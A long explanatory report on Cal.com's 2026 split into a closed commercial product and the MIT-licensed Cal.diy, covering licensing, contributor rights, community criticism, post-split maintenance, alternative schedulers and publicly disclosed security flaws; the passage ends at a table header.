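The MIT License is a few paragraphs long. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software "without restriction". The only condition is that the copyright notice and licence text stay in every copy or substantial part. The software comes "as is", without a warranty, and its authors accept no liability for damage. If a fault in Cal.diy exposed a tutor's list of pupils, the tutor would probably have no claim against the people who wrote it. A user in the Hacker News discussion *Cal.diy* pointed out that courts do not always uphold such disclaimers. The AGPL has similar ones, so the change of licence made little difference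 to liability.

### The same service under both licences

Suppose a firm takes the public code, adds a waiting list that fills cancelled appointments, and sells hosted booking to dental practices.

Under the AGPL, a firm that added a waiting list to the software and hosted it for medical practices would have to offer the source of its whole modified version to the practices and to the patients who book through it. It would not have to share patients' data or its own passwords. Any practice could pass the code to a cheaper host, which could then offer the same waiting list, though the firm could still charge for reliability and support.

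Under the MIT License, the firm can keep the waiting list's source code secret. It must keep the copyright and licence notice in its copy of the code, which the patients may never see. If it later sells the program for practices to install themselves, it can withhold the source code and forbid them to pass the program on.

| What the firm does | AGPL | MIT License |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the code but lets nobody else use it | No duty to share | No duty to share |
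| Hosts the unmodified program | No duty under section 13 | No duty to share |
| Hosts a modified version | Offer users the full source | May keep it closed |
| Sells copies of a modified version | Supply the source under the AGPL | Keep the notice; may be closed |

### Permission to relicense outsiders' code

A licence does not bind the code's owner, so Cal.com can release anything its own engineers wrote under any terms, or under several sets of terms at once. It needs permission to do the same with code that outsiders wrote. The lawyer Mitchell (2018) explains in *CLAs are Not a Sham* that everyone who writes a copyrightable part of a project has to license that part before the whole can be open source. On GitHub, contributors license their code on the repository's own terms unless they have made a separate agreement.

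The company didn't need anyone's consent to move from MIT to the AGPL in 2021, because the MIT License allows its code to become part of an AGPL project. The AGPL, however, does not allow people who receive code under it to pass that code on under the MIT License, or to offer a modified version over a network while keeping the source closed. For any outsider's AGPL contribution still in Cal.diy or the private commercial product after the split, the company had to get the contributor's permission, remove the code or replace it.

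Companies usually get this permission in advance through a contributor agreement. *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach* (Mitchell, 2023) explains that contributors keep the copyright in their work, contrary to a common belief. They can reuse the work elsewhere, but they also give the company a licence to it. If that licence is broad enough, the company can later release the code on new terms without asking again.

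It is uncertain whether Cal.com had such an agreement, or what rights contributors would have granted under it. The company's guide for contributors, *Introduction*, explains how to test a change and propose it on GitHub, but neither it nor an older version, *Contributing to Cal.com*, mentions an agreement. That doesn't rule one out, because many projects show the agreement in an automatic message when someone first proposes a change.

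Some indirect evidence suggests that Cal.com believed it had the necessary rights. The old README, which "Is it really FOSS?" quotes in *Cal.com*, offered a commercial licence to people who wanted a private copy. A company can sell an exemption from the AGPL only if it has sufficient rights over all the code. Williams announced the change to MIT without explaining how the company had obtained permission from outside contributors.

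If Cal.com lacked permission to relicense a substantial contribution, the MIT label on that part would be wrong and the contributor could still insist on the AGPL. The risk is probably small for a tutor running one booking page, but a firm that plans to sell closed software built on Cal.diy has more reason to ask Cal.com how it obtained the rights.

### Could contributors have kept the code open?

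One Hacker News user, j1elo, advised projects that want to prevent a company from doing what Cal.com did to accept plenty of outside contributions and never ask contributors to sign away the power to relicense their work. Many people then own parts of the program, so no single owner can close all of it. Another user, nextaccountic, argued that people who worry about companies abandoning open source should demand more use of the AGPL, not less.

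Mitchell calls this "locking the project open" and gives Linux as an example. It works because every contributor, including the company that started the project, has to follow the copyleft terms on everyone else's code. Such a company can still close the parts it wrote itself, but not the shared program.

The protection depends on copyleft, since anyone can make a closed version of an MIT project whether or not its contributors signed an agreement. It also depends on how much of the code outsiders wrote. A company with paid engineers can replace a few small contributions, and Cal.com had already rewritten its handling of logins and data. The lock may also prevent the project from adopting a better licence later, even if nearly everyone wants it. According to Mitchell, some projects end up locked open without having thought about it.

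Individual contributors can do little to bring this about. Mitchell writes that refusing to sign an agreement almost never makes a company change its policy, because even a fairly good contribution isn't worth that much to the company. The people who run a project have to choose the lock before a company depends on being able to relicense the code.

### Who can use the improvements?

The MIT License lets Cal.com use improvements to Cal.diy without a contributor agreement. Sourcegraph, which makes code search tools, exempts permissively licensed projects from its own contributor agreement for the same reason, according to its handbook page *CLA*.

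Under the MIT License, if a volunteer fixes a time-zone error in Cal.diy, Cal.com's engineers can copy the fix into their private code and sell the result. They have to keep the copyright and licence notice, but they don't have to pay the volunteer or share their later improvements to the same function. The company promises in the *Cal.diy* README that contributions "go directly into this project", but they can also go into the commercial product. Before the handover, the company's engineers copied security fixes in both directions, but the licence doesn't oblige them to continue.

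The MIT licence also lets anyone else sell a closed version of Cal.diy. A Hacker News user called conradev was tempted to add the paid features back and publish the result at a new address, and estimated that the AI usage needed to write them would cost less than the $630 domain name. conradev could sell that version as a closed product to compete directly with Cal.com, provided the new features did not copy the old enterprise code. If the company had a broad contributor agreement before the change, it alone could have sold a closed version of the old AGPL code, and it has now given up that privilege.

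Williams wrote that the MIT License suited the aim of giving the community "the most permissive scheduling platform possible". Another Hacker News user, BizarroLand, guessed that the company hoped volunteers would find bugs and performance problems in Cal.diy so that it could copy the fixes into its paid version. BizarroLand called this "free development hours for their main product". A commenter on the forum of Discourse, which makes open-source discussion software, asked in the thread *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* why they would ever again do anything for Cal.com or its "hobbyist 'fork'".

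Williams's description of the licence is accurate, since few licences are more permissive than MIT. Pumfleet had abandoned MIT in 2021 because he feared that large companies would take the code. That risk remained in 2026, but the company had less to lose from a permissive licence because the public code no longer contained the team features it sells and no longer ran its hosted service.

The MIT licence allows what BizarroLand guessed, but the guess is not evidence that Cal.com planned it. With a broad contributor agreement, the company could have used volunteers' work in its closed product under the AGPL too. If it had no such agreement, the change matters more, because Cal.com can now use their new work there without asking them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, since the commercial code is private.

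Volunteers who object to this can publish their own modified version of Cal.diy under the AGPL, as the MIT License permits. Cal.com could not then put their additions into its closed product without permission. The code they took from Cal.diy would still be available to everyone under MIT.

### What people may still use from the old versions

The old code remained available under the AGPL after the change of licence. Mitchell made the same point in 2023 about HashiCorp, a software company that had just abandoned its open-source licence. Its earlier releases remained available on their original terms, and he doubted that a company could revoke those terms under American law. Section 2 of the AGPL explicitly makes the permission irrevocable as long as users meet the conditions.

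The public repository therefore contains code under three sets of terms, depending on its age and location.

| Code | Terms |
|---|---|
| Calendso, before the 2021 change | MIT License |
| Cal.com from the 2021 change to April 2026, outside the enterprise code | AGPL |
| Enterprise code in old versions | Commercial licence |
| Cal.diy since the handover | MIT License |

An early Calendso README includes the line "Distributed under the MIT License", which confirms the first row. Anyone can also build a closed product on those early versions, but they lack years of later fixes and features.

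The enterprise code in old versions is still not free to use, though one Hacker News user had assumed it was. Deleting the files from the current version did not cancel the production clause that Mann quotes in *Cal.com*. A clinic that restored a version from March 2026 to get reminders would need a licence for them, as it would have in March.

Deleting only the main "ee" folder from an old version could leave commercial code elsewhere. One old snapshot of the *Enterprise Edition* has a separate package for Stripe payments and team billing, with its own licence file. "Is it really FOSS?" suggested that the free part may also stop working once all the commercial code is removed. Anyone restoring an old version needs to check that version's licence files, not the MIT file in the current one.

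Code that remains unchanged in Cal.diy is now available under MIT, assuming Cal.com had the right to relicense it, but code found only in older versions keeps its old terms. If routing forms were AGPL code, as seems likely, a developer could copy them from an old version into Cal.diy. The AGPL would then apply to the whole program, so anyone who modified it and hosted it for others would have to offer those users its source.

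Renaming the repository made mistakes easier. Ascend's *External booking engine* (2026) records a software project's decision on 17 April to reject Cal.diy and self-host Cal.com instead. The project's team had checked the licence at Cal.com's old GitHub address, found the MIT License there, and concluded that Cal.com had dropped the AGPL. Because GitHub redirects that address, they were almost certainly reading Cal.diy's licence. They also expected to get round-robin booking, which the company had removed from the Cal.diy repository three days before the decision.

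### Is production use allowed?

In the *Cal.diy* README, the company advises against production use, but the MIT License does not prohibit it. According to the README, the licence covers the entire codebase. It has no exception for businesses, so even a hosting company can sell access to Cal.diy. The wording of the advice resembles that of the old enterprise licence, which legally restricted production use.

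Hacker News users disagreed about why the company included the advice. One called it a "legal liability shield". Another, Reubend, replied that the MIT License already excluded liability and suspected that the company was preparing people for slower security fixes. Both could be partly right, because a prominent warning can make the risk clear to people who never read the licence.

Cal.com's advice against using Cal.diy in production can still put businesses off. Ascend recorded that it rejected Cal.diy on "vendor positioning, not on licensing". Its team thought it would be indefensible to run client bookings on software that the vendor labelled unsuitable for production, even if the MIT License allowed it.

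## FOSS Force's criticism and the replies

The charge that Cal.diy is a crippled edition comes from a short FOSS Force article published between 15 and 17 April 2026. Its writer admitted to not having installed Cal.diy.

### What FOSS Force wrote

The writer had been meaning to try Cal.com and was disappointed to take it off the list. Most of the article is about the closing of the code, and that part is fairer to the company than the headline suggests. The writer found it refreshing that Cal.com had not complained about people using its code without paying. The article also quotes Pumfleet's security argument at length before rejecting it as "security through obscurity".

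The writer also credited the company with being honest about its new licence. According to FOSS Force, companies that abandon open source usually pretend to still be open by choosing a "fauxpen" (fake open) source-available licence, but Cal.com's new licence "doesn't even pretend to look like open source". The credit is deserved. Until April, Cal.com kept source-available code in a repository it advertised as open source. Since then, it has been clear that its commercial product is closed and Cal.diy is open.

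The criticism of Cal.diy takes up only a few lines. Under the headline, the writer says that Cal.com "tosses a crippled 'community' edition to keep its cred". Near the end, the writer calls the release a "hush puppy" (a fried cornmeal ball that, according to a popular story, cooks threw to dogs to quiet them) and says it "looks a whole lot like crippleware". The writer then quotes Pumfleet's paragraph about Cal.diy and gives the release faint praise "without even trying it on for size".

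The article does not name any function missing from Cal.diy. It also combines two separate accusations. "Crippled" is about what Cal.diy can do, which anyone can check, while "to keep its cred" is about why the company released it. Neither accusation proves the other, since a company could publish a badly reduced edition out of goodwill or an excellent one purely for publicity.

### Which users lost something

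Crippleware is software released with important functions removed so that users will pay for the full version. The word seems to fit Cal.diy, which lacks team booking and reminders, both of which Cal.com sells. But much of what is missing was never free to use in production, and some users lost much more than others.

People who took bookings on their own lost almost no features they had a right to use, except probably routing forms. One Hacker News user called the change "a big nothing" because anyone who had used the free code could continue with Cal.diy.

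That is wrong for small groups. A user called theturtletalks, who runs a directory of open-source alternatives, wrote in the *Cal.diy* thread on Hacker News that their self-hosted Cal.com had team features, which they called "a bit hacky". They did not mention a paid licence. Their installation lost nothing on 14 April, since a self-hosted program changes only when its owner updates it. But they now had to choose between an old version with team booking, for which the company would no longer publish fixes, and Cal.diy, which lacked team booking. They thought they might build an alternative over the weekend.

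Customers of the hosted service kept all their functions, but some felt they could no longer leave without losing some of them. In the same thread, lrvick, who was cancelling two companies' subscriptions, wrote that they would pay for a hosted service only if they could move away from it without giving up any functions. Even before April, that freedom was more limited than lrvick thought, because a company that moved to its own server needed a licence to use the enterprise features in production.

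| User | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with a free installation | Core booking, probably routing forms | Core booking |
| Small group with a free installation | Team booking for some, without a clear right to it | No team booking in Cal.diy |
| Business with a self-hosting licence | Full product | Full product from a private repository |
| Customer of the hosted service | Chosen plan, with readable code | Same plan, with closed code |

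The other part of the definition, getting users to pay, is easier to settle because the company is open about it. In a box near the top of the *Cal.diy* README, it tells anyone with commercial needs to "use Cal.com, not Cal.diy" and links to its sales page. In *Self-Hosted Scheduling Platforms*, a later guide on the company's website, van Ravesteijn likewise tells teams that want to self-host to ask about the Enterprise plan, because Cal.diy has no team features.

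Van Ravesteijn also gives readers a checklist for choosing a self-hosted scheduler. According to the checklist, a good scheduler includes "reminders, rescheduling, team scheduling, and reporting", and a self-hosted edition that lacks features a business needs is a warning sign. Cal.diy has only rescheduling out of those four, so a business that followed the company's own checklist would probably reject it.

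FOSS Force called Cal.diy "crippled" without distinguishing between kinds of users. The word is rude but fair for what the software offers a five-person clinic, though it poorly describes what a tutor gets.

### The warning against production use

Critics have a better argument in the company's own advice than in the missing functions. The README opens with a warning that Cal.diy is "strictly recommended for personal, non-production use". It adds that self-hosting takes advanced knowledge of servers, databases and the protection of sensitive data, and that people should proceed only if they are comfortable with those responsibilities.

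Taken literally, the warning rules out almost any use of the program, because a booking page that real visitors use is in production even if it belongs to one person. Yet later in the same README, the company says it designed Cal.diy for people who want "full control over their scheduling infrastructure", and gives separate commands for updating the database "in a production environment". Those commands are probably left over from the old README, but they make it harder to tell how seriously to take the warning.

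Cal.com gave very different advice in a blog post eleven months before the split. *Open Source Scheduling* (16 May 2025) told companies with sensitive information that running open-source scheduling software on their own servers "can offer an extra layer of security". It said they could set stricter access rules, use their own firewalls and comply more easily with privacy laws such as HIPAA and the EU's GDPR. It also claimed that open-source communities often fix bugs "much faster than in closed systems", nearly the opposite of what Pumfleet argued in April 2026.

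In the *Cal.diy* thread, FlamingMoe compared the two passages and wrote that they could not trust a company that "does a bait and switch like this". Another user, Ethee, saw no contradiction. Ethee replied that self-hosting does offer more security, but that self-hosters are responsible for doing it properly and Cal.com was only declining to support them. A third user, jiusanzhou, found it ironic that the company would not recommend a fork of its own production-grade software for production use.

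The 2025 post is weaker evidence than FlamingMoe suggested. Another copy of *Open Source Scheduling* on the company's site credits it to a "Guest Contributor", and the text discusses open-source schedulers in general, mentioning Cal.com only in a closing invitation to sign up. But the idea did not come only from a guest writer. Pumfleet told VentureBeat in 2021 that being able to run and inspect the software mattered most in health care and government. *What is Cal.com?*, a guide from before the split, lists the lack of self-hosting for "sensitive data requirements" among the limitations of tools like Calendly.

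Ethee was right that control and responsibility go together. The old free edition also came without support, so a plain disclaimer of support would have changed little. The new warning goes further and advises against any serious use.

The company still recommends self-hosting for sensitive data, however. Van Ravesteijn calls control over information such as patient records "often the main reason to self-host", but for commercial use he now recommends the Enterprise plan, which customers have to arrange through the sales department. A clinic that had followed the 2025 advice with the free edition would need a paid contract to follow the 2026 advice, and might well feel tricked. But a bait and switch in the strict sense has to be intended from the start, and there is no evidence that the founders intended one.

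### Was Cal.diy released to protect the company's reputation?

FOSS Force's remark about "cred" refers to the release of Cal.diy, not the closing of the production code. The writer offered no evidence for it. Pumfleet said instead that the company released Cal.diy because it wanted "a truly open version" to remain available.

Cal.com had a reputation to protect. A podcast interview with Pumfleet on Podbean, recorded while the code was still open, has chapters on why open source is "crucial for infrastructure companies" and on building trust through "radical transparency". Users on Hacker News recalled that the company had launched coss.com only the year before, and one called the launch an "aggressive and public commitment to open source". Another, who advises startups, wrote that for companies with investors open source is largely "a branding concept", but this was a comment on the industry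 in general, and the adviser did not claim to know how Cal.com had made its decision.

Other facts fit poorly with the theory that the company released Cal.diy mainly for show. Pumfleet published "Open source is dead" the day after announcing Cal.diy, which was unlikely to win over open-source developers. The warning in the README was also unlikely to win them over. In May he took part in a panel on open source at Web Summit, where the moderator asked him about the closure almost immediately. According to the transcript on apenwarr.ca, he never mentioned Cal.diy, though the panel was an obvious place to promote it.

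Pumfleet also said on that panel that some people want to be open source "just because it's the popular thing". He was talking about fashions in the technology industry rather than confessing to this himself, and he went on to recommend that each company do what is sensible for it.

Cal.com probably hoped that Cal.diy would soften the reaction to closing its code, but it may also have sincerely wanted to leave something open. The evidence is too thin to conclude that reputation was the main motive. If it was, the release failed with at least part of its audience. A commenter in the Discourse forum thread *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* knew about Cal.diy and still wrote that Cal.com had thrown away "all the trust they created".

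### Was AI the reason or the excuse?

FOSS Force largely accepted that Cal.com had closed its code for security and argued only that this would not work. Others doubted that security was the reason. Sourav Rudra of It's FOSS went through Cal.diy's missing features, the warning and the advice to buy the commercial product, then asked, without answering, whether AI was "the catalyst or the perfect scapegoat".

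Forum users were more certain, though none of those quoted here showed inside knowledge of the company or gave revenue figures. On Hacker News, OsrsNeedsf2P supposed that Cal.com was having trouble turning free users into paying ones. Another user suspected that the company feared "copyright-washing", in which someone has an AI rewrite a program so that the original licence no longer applies. In the *Cal.diy* thread, luma argued that open source is good for attracting users but bad for earning money, so companies drop it once they have grown. The user hungryhobbit offered to bet $100 that the reasons were commercial, and compared the announcement to companies presenting unpopular layoffs as AI efficiency gains.

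The user pietz argued that Claude Mythos had been in the news for only two or three weeks, which seemed a short time to give up a core principle. But ZDNet, as summarized on Ben's Bites, reported that the move "isn't about Mythos" and was a response to modern AI tools more broadly. Pumfleet gave ZDNet the example of Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced. The company had also rewritten parts of its production code in private before April, so the decision was probably less sudden than it looked.

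A complaint by franga2000 in the *Cal.diy* thread is harder to answer. The user called Cal.diy the "same code but with enterprise features stripped out" and took that as proof that security was not the real reason for closing the code. If publishing the code endangered customers, the company was still publishing a lot of it. The description is too simple, because the company kept its rewritten handling of logins and data private, but the two codebases still had much in common.

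The choice of what to remove from the public code also looks commercial. Peer Richelsen advised open-source applications to make all their code, or the sensitive parts of it, private, according to Rentier Digital's *Open Source Died Yesterday. AI Killed It. What Replaces It Is Worse*. Cal.com removed premium usernames and dashboards, which are not obviously sensitive, from Cal.diy and left in the code that connects to people's calendars. Williams wrote that the separation "comes down to commercial and enterprise features". Security may explain why the production code is private, but it does not explain why the free edition lacks team booking, because the booking code that Cal.com did publish might help attackers just as the team code might have.

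### Cal.com's answers and its defenders

Pumfleet, Richelsen and the maintainers do not appear to have replied to FOSS Force directly. At Web Summit, Pumfleet came closest to answering the doubts about motive when the moderator asked whether customers had raised concerns about their data with the company. According to the transcript on apenwarr.ca, he did not say that they had, but said the company had a duty to protect them and had carried out "a bit of a risk assessment".

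Van Ravesteijn repeated in his guide that the company closed the code for "one reason: security". The guide includes a nine-minute video in which Pumfleet explains the decision and what Cal.diy means for the open-source community.

Some Hacker News users defended the company. When a critic said that Cal.com had raised about $32 million from investors and could afford to scan its own code, one defender asked whether it had ever promised to keep that code open forever. If not, this user saw no reason to expect it to pay for a new scan after every change. Another argued that a breach would mean "massive liability" for a business that holds customers' data, while a project that offers its code without a warranty risks little. A third could understand the decision even if money was the real reason, because AI tools were flooding maintainers with worthless bug reports and proposed changes.

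Cal.com had no duty to publish anything new. It could have archived the public repository in April and left people with the old AGPL versions. Instead it released code that passed its automated checks, under one of the most permissive licences, and found maintainers who already knew the program. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the company owed the public its future work, but it doesn't answer the charge that the edition is crippled, because code released voluntarily can still be incomplete.

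In the *Cal.diy* thread, theturtletalks wrote that open-source projects are sometimes abandoned but rarely do what Cal.com did. pastel8739 asked whether they would really have preferred the project to be abandoned. sreekanth850 replied that the problem was using open source to gain contributions and attention and then turning people away. Self-hosters are better off with Cal.diy than with an archived repository, but that is little comfort to volunteers who improved the old code because they expected the product to stay open. One past contributor on Hacker News was more forgiving. They had "fond memories" of Cal.com and had learned to handle a kind of codebase they could not find at work in their part of the world.

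## Maintenance and use from May to December 2026

Volunteers kept sending changes to Cal.diy after the split, and the project was still receiving new code in November. But the maintainers do not seem to have published a release since the split. Anyone who downloads the latest numbered version gets Cal.com as it was in about March, before the company removed the commercial features.

### Activity on GitHub

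The tracking site SourcePulse, in its late-May entry *Cal.diy*, counted 212 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 61 issues (bug reports or requests) over 30 days. These figures do not show how many submissions the maintainers accepted. The newest commit was about a week old at the time.

The project had gained 2,583 stars in the same 30 days, probably helped by the publicity. By late November, OpenAlternative's *Cal.com* listed 50,443 stars, with 927 added in the previous 30 days. That was still faster than just before the announcement, when the repository gained about 500 stars between 22 March and 15 April. However, starring a repository takes one click, and many people who did so may never have installed the program. The newest commit in the November listing was 15 days old.

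Two pull requests from the spring show how long a contributor could wait. On 16 May, *fix(bookings): propagate Google Meet videoCallUrl metadata* (4arjun, 2026) proposed a fix for a fault in self-hosted version 6.2. The program created a Google Meet link for a booking but did not reliably store it or pass it on to other programs. A tutor's webhook reminders could therefore go out without the lesson link. An automatic reply said that a maintainer would review the change soon. An AI review tool found the same fault in the rescheduling code, and 4arjun extended the fix and added tests. GitHub's automation then twice marked the pull request as inactive. On 3 June, 4arjun asked the developer bandhan-majumder to look at it.

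The other contributor, jeevan6996, had been waiting since 4 April, ten days before the split. *docs(self-hosting): document docker webapp URL mismatch troubleshooting* (jeevan6996, 2026) proposed clearer instructions for Docker users. The full test suite runs on an outsider's change only after a maintainer adds a label. jeevan6996 asked for the label several times in April and was still asking in June.

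Two cases out of more than 200 are not a fair sample, and someone was accepting changes. Changes to the *Cal.diy* README between late May and August added a workaround for Windows users whose database setup failed and removed the link to Discussions, GitHub's forum for questions. But jeevan6996 needed only a label, so the maintainers were probably short of time, as might be expected if a few former interns had replaced a whole engineering team.

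The automatic reply to 4arjun also said that changes to Cal.diy "will not be deployed to the Cal.com production app". The MIT License allows the company to use them, so the statement describes its practice and is not a binding promise. This practice may discourage some volunteers. According to Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community*, developers used to find the program on GitHub, host it themselves, report problems and later bring it to their employers. Closing the production code weakened that cycle, because a developer who improves Cal.diy no longer directly improves the product an employer might pay for.

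### The latest release is older than Cal.diy

A release is a numbered snapshot of the code that its developers consider ready to use. In late November, OpenAlternative still listed v6.2.0 as the latest release, but that version came out before the split. NewReleases' *github calcom/cal.com v6.2.0*, a notice for people who follow the project, listed it under the old name by 2 March. NewReleases' *github calcom/cal.diy v6.2.0* has the same notes under the new name, including a fix to the page for managing team members. The company removed teams about six weeks later. The v6.2.0 download therefore almost certainly contains the old Cal.com code, although it now comes from a repository called Cal.diy.

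Cal.com used to release new versions often. OSV's *CVE-2026-63768* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists 17 releases in the 6.1 series alone. The July entry describes Cal.diy "through 6.2.0" as affected, which suggests that 6.2.0 was still the latest release.

People who install a numbered version instead of the current code may be bound by a different licence. OpenAlternative lists "MIT" beside "v6.2.0", but that version is still under the AGPL and the commercial licence. A firm that modified v6.2.0 and sold it as a closed hosted service would break the AGPL, even though it had downloaded the code from an MIT-licensed project.

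People who install v6.2.0 also miss later fixes. Its release notes mention an update of the axios library to version 1.13.5, but Williams wrote that the engineers moved to 1.15.0 before the handover to fix critical flaws. Anyone who installs v6.2.0 unchanged would almost certainly get the older version.

Some self-hosters depend on packages made by others, so they have little choice of version. In May, *Skip older Cal packages* by tom.westphal described an attempt to update an installation on Cloudron, where the newest package still contained Cal.com 6.2.0.

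The installation steps in the README avoid this problem because they copy the current code, which is Cal.diy itself, with the MIT License and every change the maintainers have accepted. But without releases, no version number shows which code the maintainers considered finished. A careful self-hoster has to record which commit is running, try each update on a test copy first, and be ready to return to the earlier commit.

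### Are there still Docker images?

In the email that raphaelcosta quoted in the Hacker News thread *Cal.diy*, Cal.com said it would stop providing public Docker images. It was probably writing to businesses that run the enterprise edition, so the email does not show whether anyone publishes images of Cal.diy. The README refers to an image called "calcom/cal.diy" on Docker Hub, a public store for Docker images.

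The README is weak evidence that anyone publishes a ready-made Docker image of Cal.diy. In August it still gave v5.6.19 as the example version, which is much older than the split. The company's installation guide, *Docker*, gave the same example in June for the old image, "calcom/cal.com", so someone seems to have changed only the image name in the README. El Haddad found no ready-made image in September, so self-hosters will probably have to build their own.

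The README could also mislead people who already use an image. Its update instructions use the command "docker compose pull", which downloads the newest published image. If nobody publishes new images, users will get no fixes, however often they run the command.

According to the README, a database has to be available while an image is being built, and the default settings allow the build tool about 4 GB of memory, more than the cheapest rented servers have. The builder also has to supply the installation's public web address, because the build writes it into the program. jeevan6996's instructions were about this step. If the image still contains the test address "localhost", people who log in or connect a calendar through an outside account can get stuck in an endless loop.

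### Choices for existing self-hosters

People who ran the free version of Cal.com before April can keep it, move to Cal.diy, pay for the private code, or switch to another program.

| Choice | Software cost | Team booking | Who supplies repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on an old AGPL version | Free | In some installations, without a clear right to it | The self-hoster |
| Move to Cal.diy | Free | No | Cal.diy's maintainers |
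| Buy access to the private code | Price on request | Yes | Cal.com |
| Switch to another program | Free for those described below | Depends on the program | That program's developers |

**Staying on an old version** takes no work at first, but the risk grows as people discover more flaws. The owner can copy fixes from Cal.diy, though this gets harder as the two versions diverge. For someone who wants to stay, the last commit before the company removed features is a better choice than v6.2.0, because it has the same licences and about six more weeks of fixes.

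An old version does not guarantee team features either. By mid-March, a month before the split, a user named Teiluj had complained in *Tymeslot*, a thread on Cloudron's forum, that the ability to create and manage teams in Cal.com had "suddenly disappeared". Nobody in the thread explained why, but the cause may have been a fault or a stricter licence check.

**Moving to Cal.diy** means downloading the new code, updating the libraries it uses, changing the database to match and rebuilding the program. The README explains these steps, but neither it nor Williams's post explains what happens to existing teams, their members or their bookings. Factory's wiki suggests that some team fields remain in the database definition, so the data might survive where users cannot see it. This is a guess, and a later update could delete those fields.

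The README warns that the command for updating a development database can erase its contents "in some cases", and gives a different command for production. If an upgrade deletes the team records, going back to the old program will not restore them without a backup. A small clinic that wants to try the move should therefore copy its database first and run the upgrade on the copy.

Users who pay for the private code keep the full product and the company's fixes, but a small group may find this too expensive, especially if the 30-user minimum in Mann's note *Cal.com* still applies.

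A self-hoster who switches to another program has to set up appointment types, working hours and calendar connections again, and replace every booking link on websites and in emails. In return, they get a program whose developers still want people to run it for real work.

One option is cal.rs, a newer AGPL program. A Hacker News user called \_ache\_ wrote that it "absolutely rocks", but had only just installed it, so the praise is weak evidence of how reliable the program is over months. Their only complaint was that it supported just one of the two common ways to encrypt the connection to a mail server. Another user objected that AI seemed to have written most of the code. The user hocuspocus replied that the program's makers work at Vates, the company that maintains the server software XCP-ng, and know what running an open-source project involves.

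Tymeslot is a better match for the tutor. According to Digital Escape Tools' *Tymeslot*, it sends automatic reminder emails with links for cancelling or moving an appointment, which Cal.diy cannot do by itself. It also takes payments through Stripe and connects to Google, Outlook and Apple calendars. Unlike Cal.com's, its licence has become less restrictive. When its developer, ekevu123, presented it on Cloudron's forum, it was under the Elastic License 2.0, a source-available licence that forbids offering the program to others as a hosted service. By October it was under the AGPL, with every feature free for self-hosters.

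Tymeslot was still in beta in March, and an early tester had trouble signing up through GitHub and choosing the right time zone. ekevu123 could not reproduce the GitHub problem but said the rest was fixed. ekevu123 also said in the same thread that team booking would take a few more weeks and come as a separate package, so the clinic would need to check whether it has been released.

Easy!Appointments, which El Haddad recommended, already handles several staff members. Its developers were still working on it in September, when Easy!Appointments' *Online Appointment Scheduler* offered version 1.6.0 for download and a test version of 1.6.1.

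### Has an independent fork restored the missing features?

No public fork that restores the removed features seems to have attracted a following by December. QuantiMeet came closest in October with its round-robin and collective events, but it can keep those additions private.

In the Lemmy thread *What are your thoughts on cal.com changing to cal.diy?*, a user called Cyber replied to neon_nova, suggesting that someone could fork Cal.diy and have AI write "the missing bits". Cyber added that the $15 per user neon_nova had been paying each month could even pay for a developer. neon_nova was already using AI to build a separate booking system and hoped to have it on a test server by the end of the day.

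Other companies' licence changes had led to large forks. HashiCorp put Terraform, its tool for setting up servers, under a more restrictive licence in 2023, and a fork called OpenTofu appeared within weeks (Trend Reader, 2026). Valkey began in 2024 as a fork of the database Redis, after Redis's owner also changed its licence. Companies that depended on Terraform and Redis paid for much of the work on the forks to protect their businesses. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* explains that the new terms stopped large commercial users from selling competing services without paying.

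On Hacker News, miki123211 saw the lack of a similar fork as a sign that few people had used the open-source version of Cal.com. ValentineC thought long-tested reliability mattered less for a booking page than for a database like Redis, and wrote that it would be cleaner to have an AI model extract specifications and tests from the old code and then build a new program. Another user, ale, called the codebase "absolute hell" and far too complicated, which would also put people off maintaining a fork.

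miki123211's explanation is plausible if it refers to companies with money at stake. Thousands of individual users would not necessarily produce a fork like OpenTofu, because few of them could pay engineers, and most could simply move to Cal.diy. ValentineC's point about rebuilding fits what neon_nova did and what theturtletalks was considering. Neither of them needed to persuade other people to maintain a large shared codebase.

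The old licences probably mattered as well. Developers could start OpenTofu and Valkey from the last open versions of Terraform and Redis and keep the functions that users depended on. Developers who forked the last AGPL version of Cal.com would have had to write its team features and workflows again, because these were at least partly enterprise code.

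## Security flaws reported in Cal.diy and the case for closing the code

Three months before closing its code, Cal.com disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over any account. *Authentication Bypass via Unvalidated Email in Custom JWT Callback* (pedroccastro, 2026) described the flaw on the project's GitHub page on 13 January. A researcher known as jaydns had found it and reported it through Veri-Labs, according to HEAL Security's *Critical Cal.com Vulnerability Let Attackers Bypass Authentication and Hijack any User Account*.

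After someone logs in, Cal.com gives their browser a digital token that identifies them on every later page. The program did not properly check one detail in this token, so it could treat one user as another. An attacker who knew a victim's email address could access the victim's bookings, connected services and billing details, and use the victim's administrator powers if the victim had any. Two-factor login did not prevent this, because the error happened after login.

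The flaw, CVE-2026-23478, has a severity score of 10, the highest possible. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), it affected every version from 3.1.6 until the company fixed it in 6.0.7. The code for all of these releases, about 400 in total, was public, but the flaw was not found quickly.

The hosted service had the same flaw. pedroccastro wrote that the company patched it there immediately and had no indication that anyone had exploited it. Self-hosters had to update their own installations, and PT Security's *PT-2026-2806* put the number potentially affected at about 7,000.

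This was one of three reports of serious login or account flaws in two months. In December 2025 the company had fixed a flaw that could let an attacker skip the password check. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it as critical in *CVE-2025-66489* (2025). At the end of January, *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) reported further flaws that the firm Gecko Security had found in the hosted service. One let an attacker take over accounts through the organization sign-up process. Others let any logged-in user read or delete other people's bookings. Gecko showed that the attacks worked, and Cal.com fixed the flaws.

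Underhill saw Gecko's research as a sign of how useful AI-assisted analysis had become for finding flaws that involve several steps. That supports Pumfleet's claim that AI was changing the risk. But in both January cases, outsiders reported the flaws to the company, and there was no public evidence that criminals had used them first.

### Flaws recorded from May to August 2026

The table lists six flaws that databases recorded against Cal.diy after the split. The May rows come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9303* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-9304* (2026) and *CVE-2026-9349* (2026). The July rows come from OSV, including its *CVE-2026-16624* (2026), and the August row comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57858* (2026). The score for CVE-2026-63768 comes from *calcom*, an online list of CVEs for the company's software, and the score for CVE-2026-16624 comes from OpenCVE (2026).

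| Flaw | Published | Versions affected | Severity | What it exposed | Fix |
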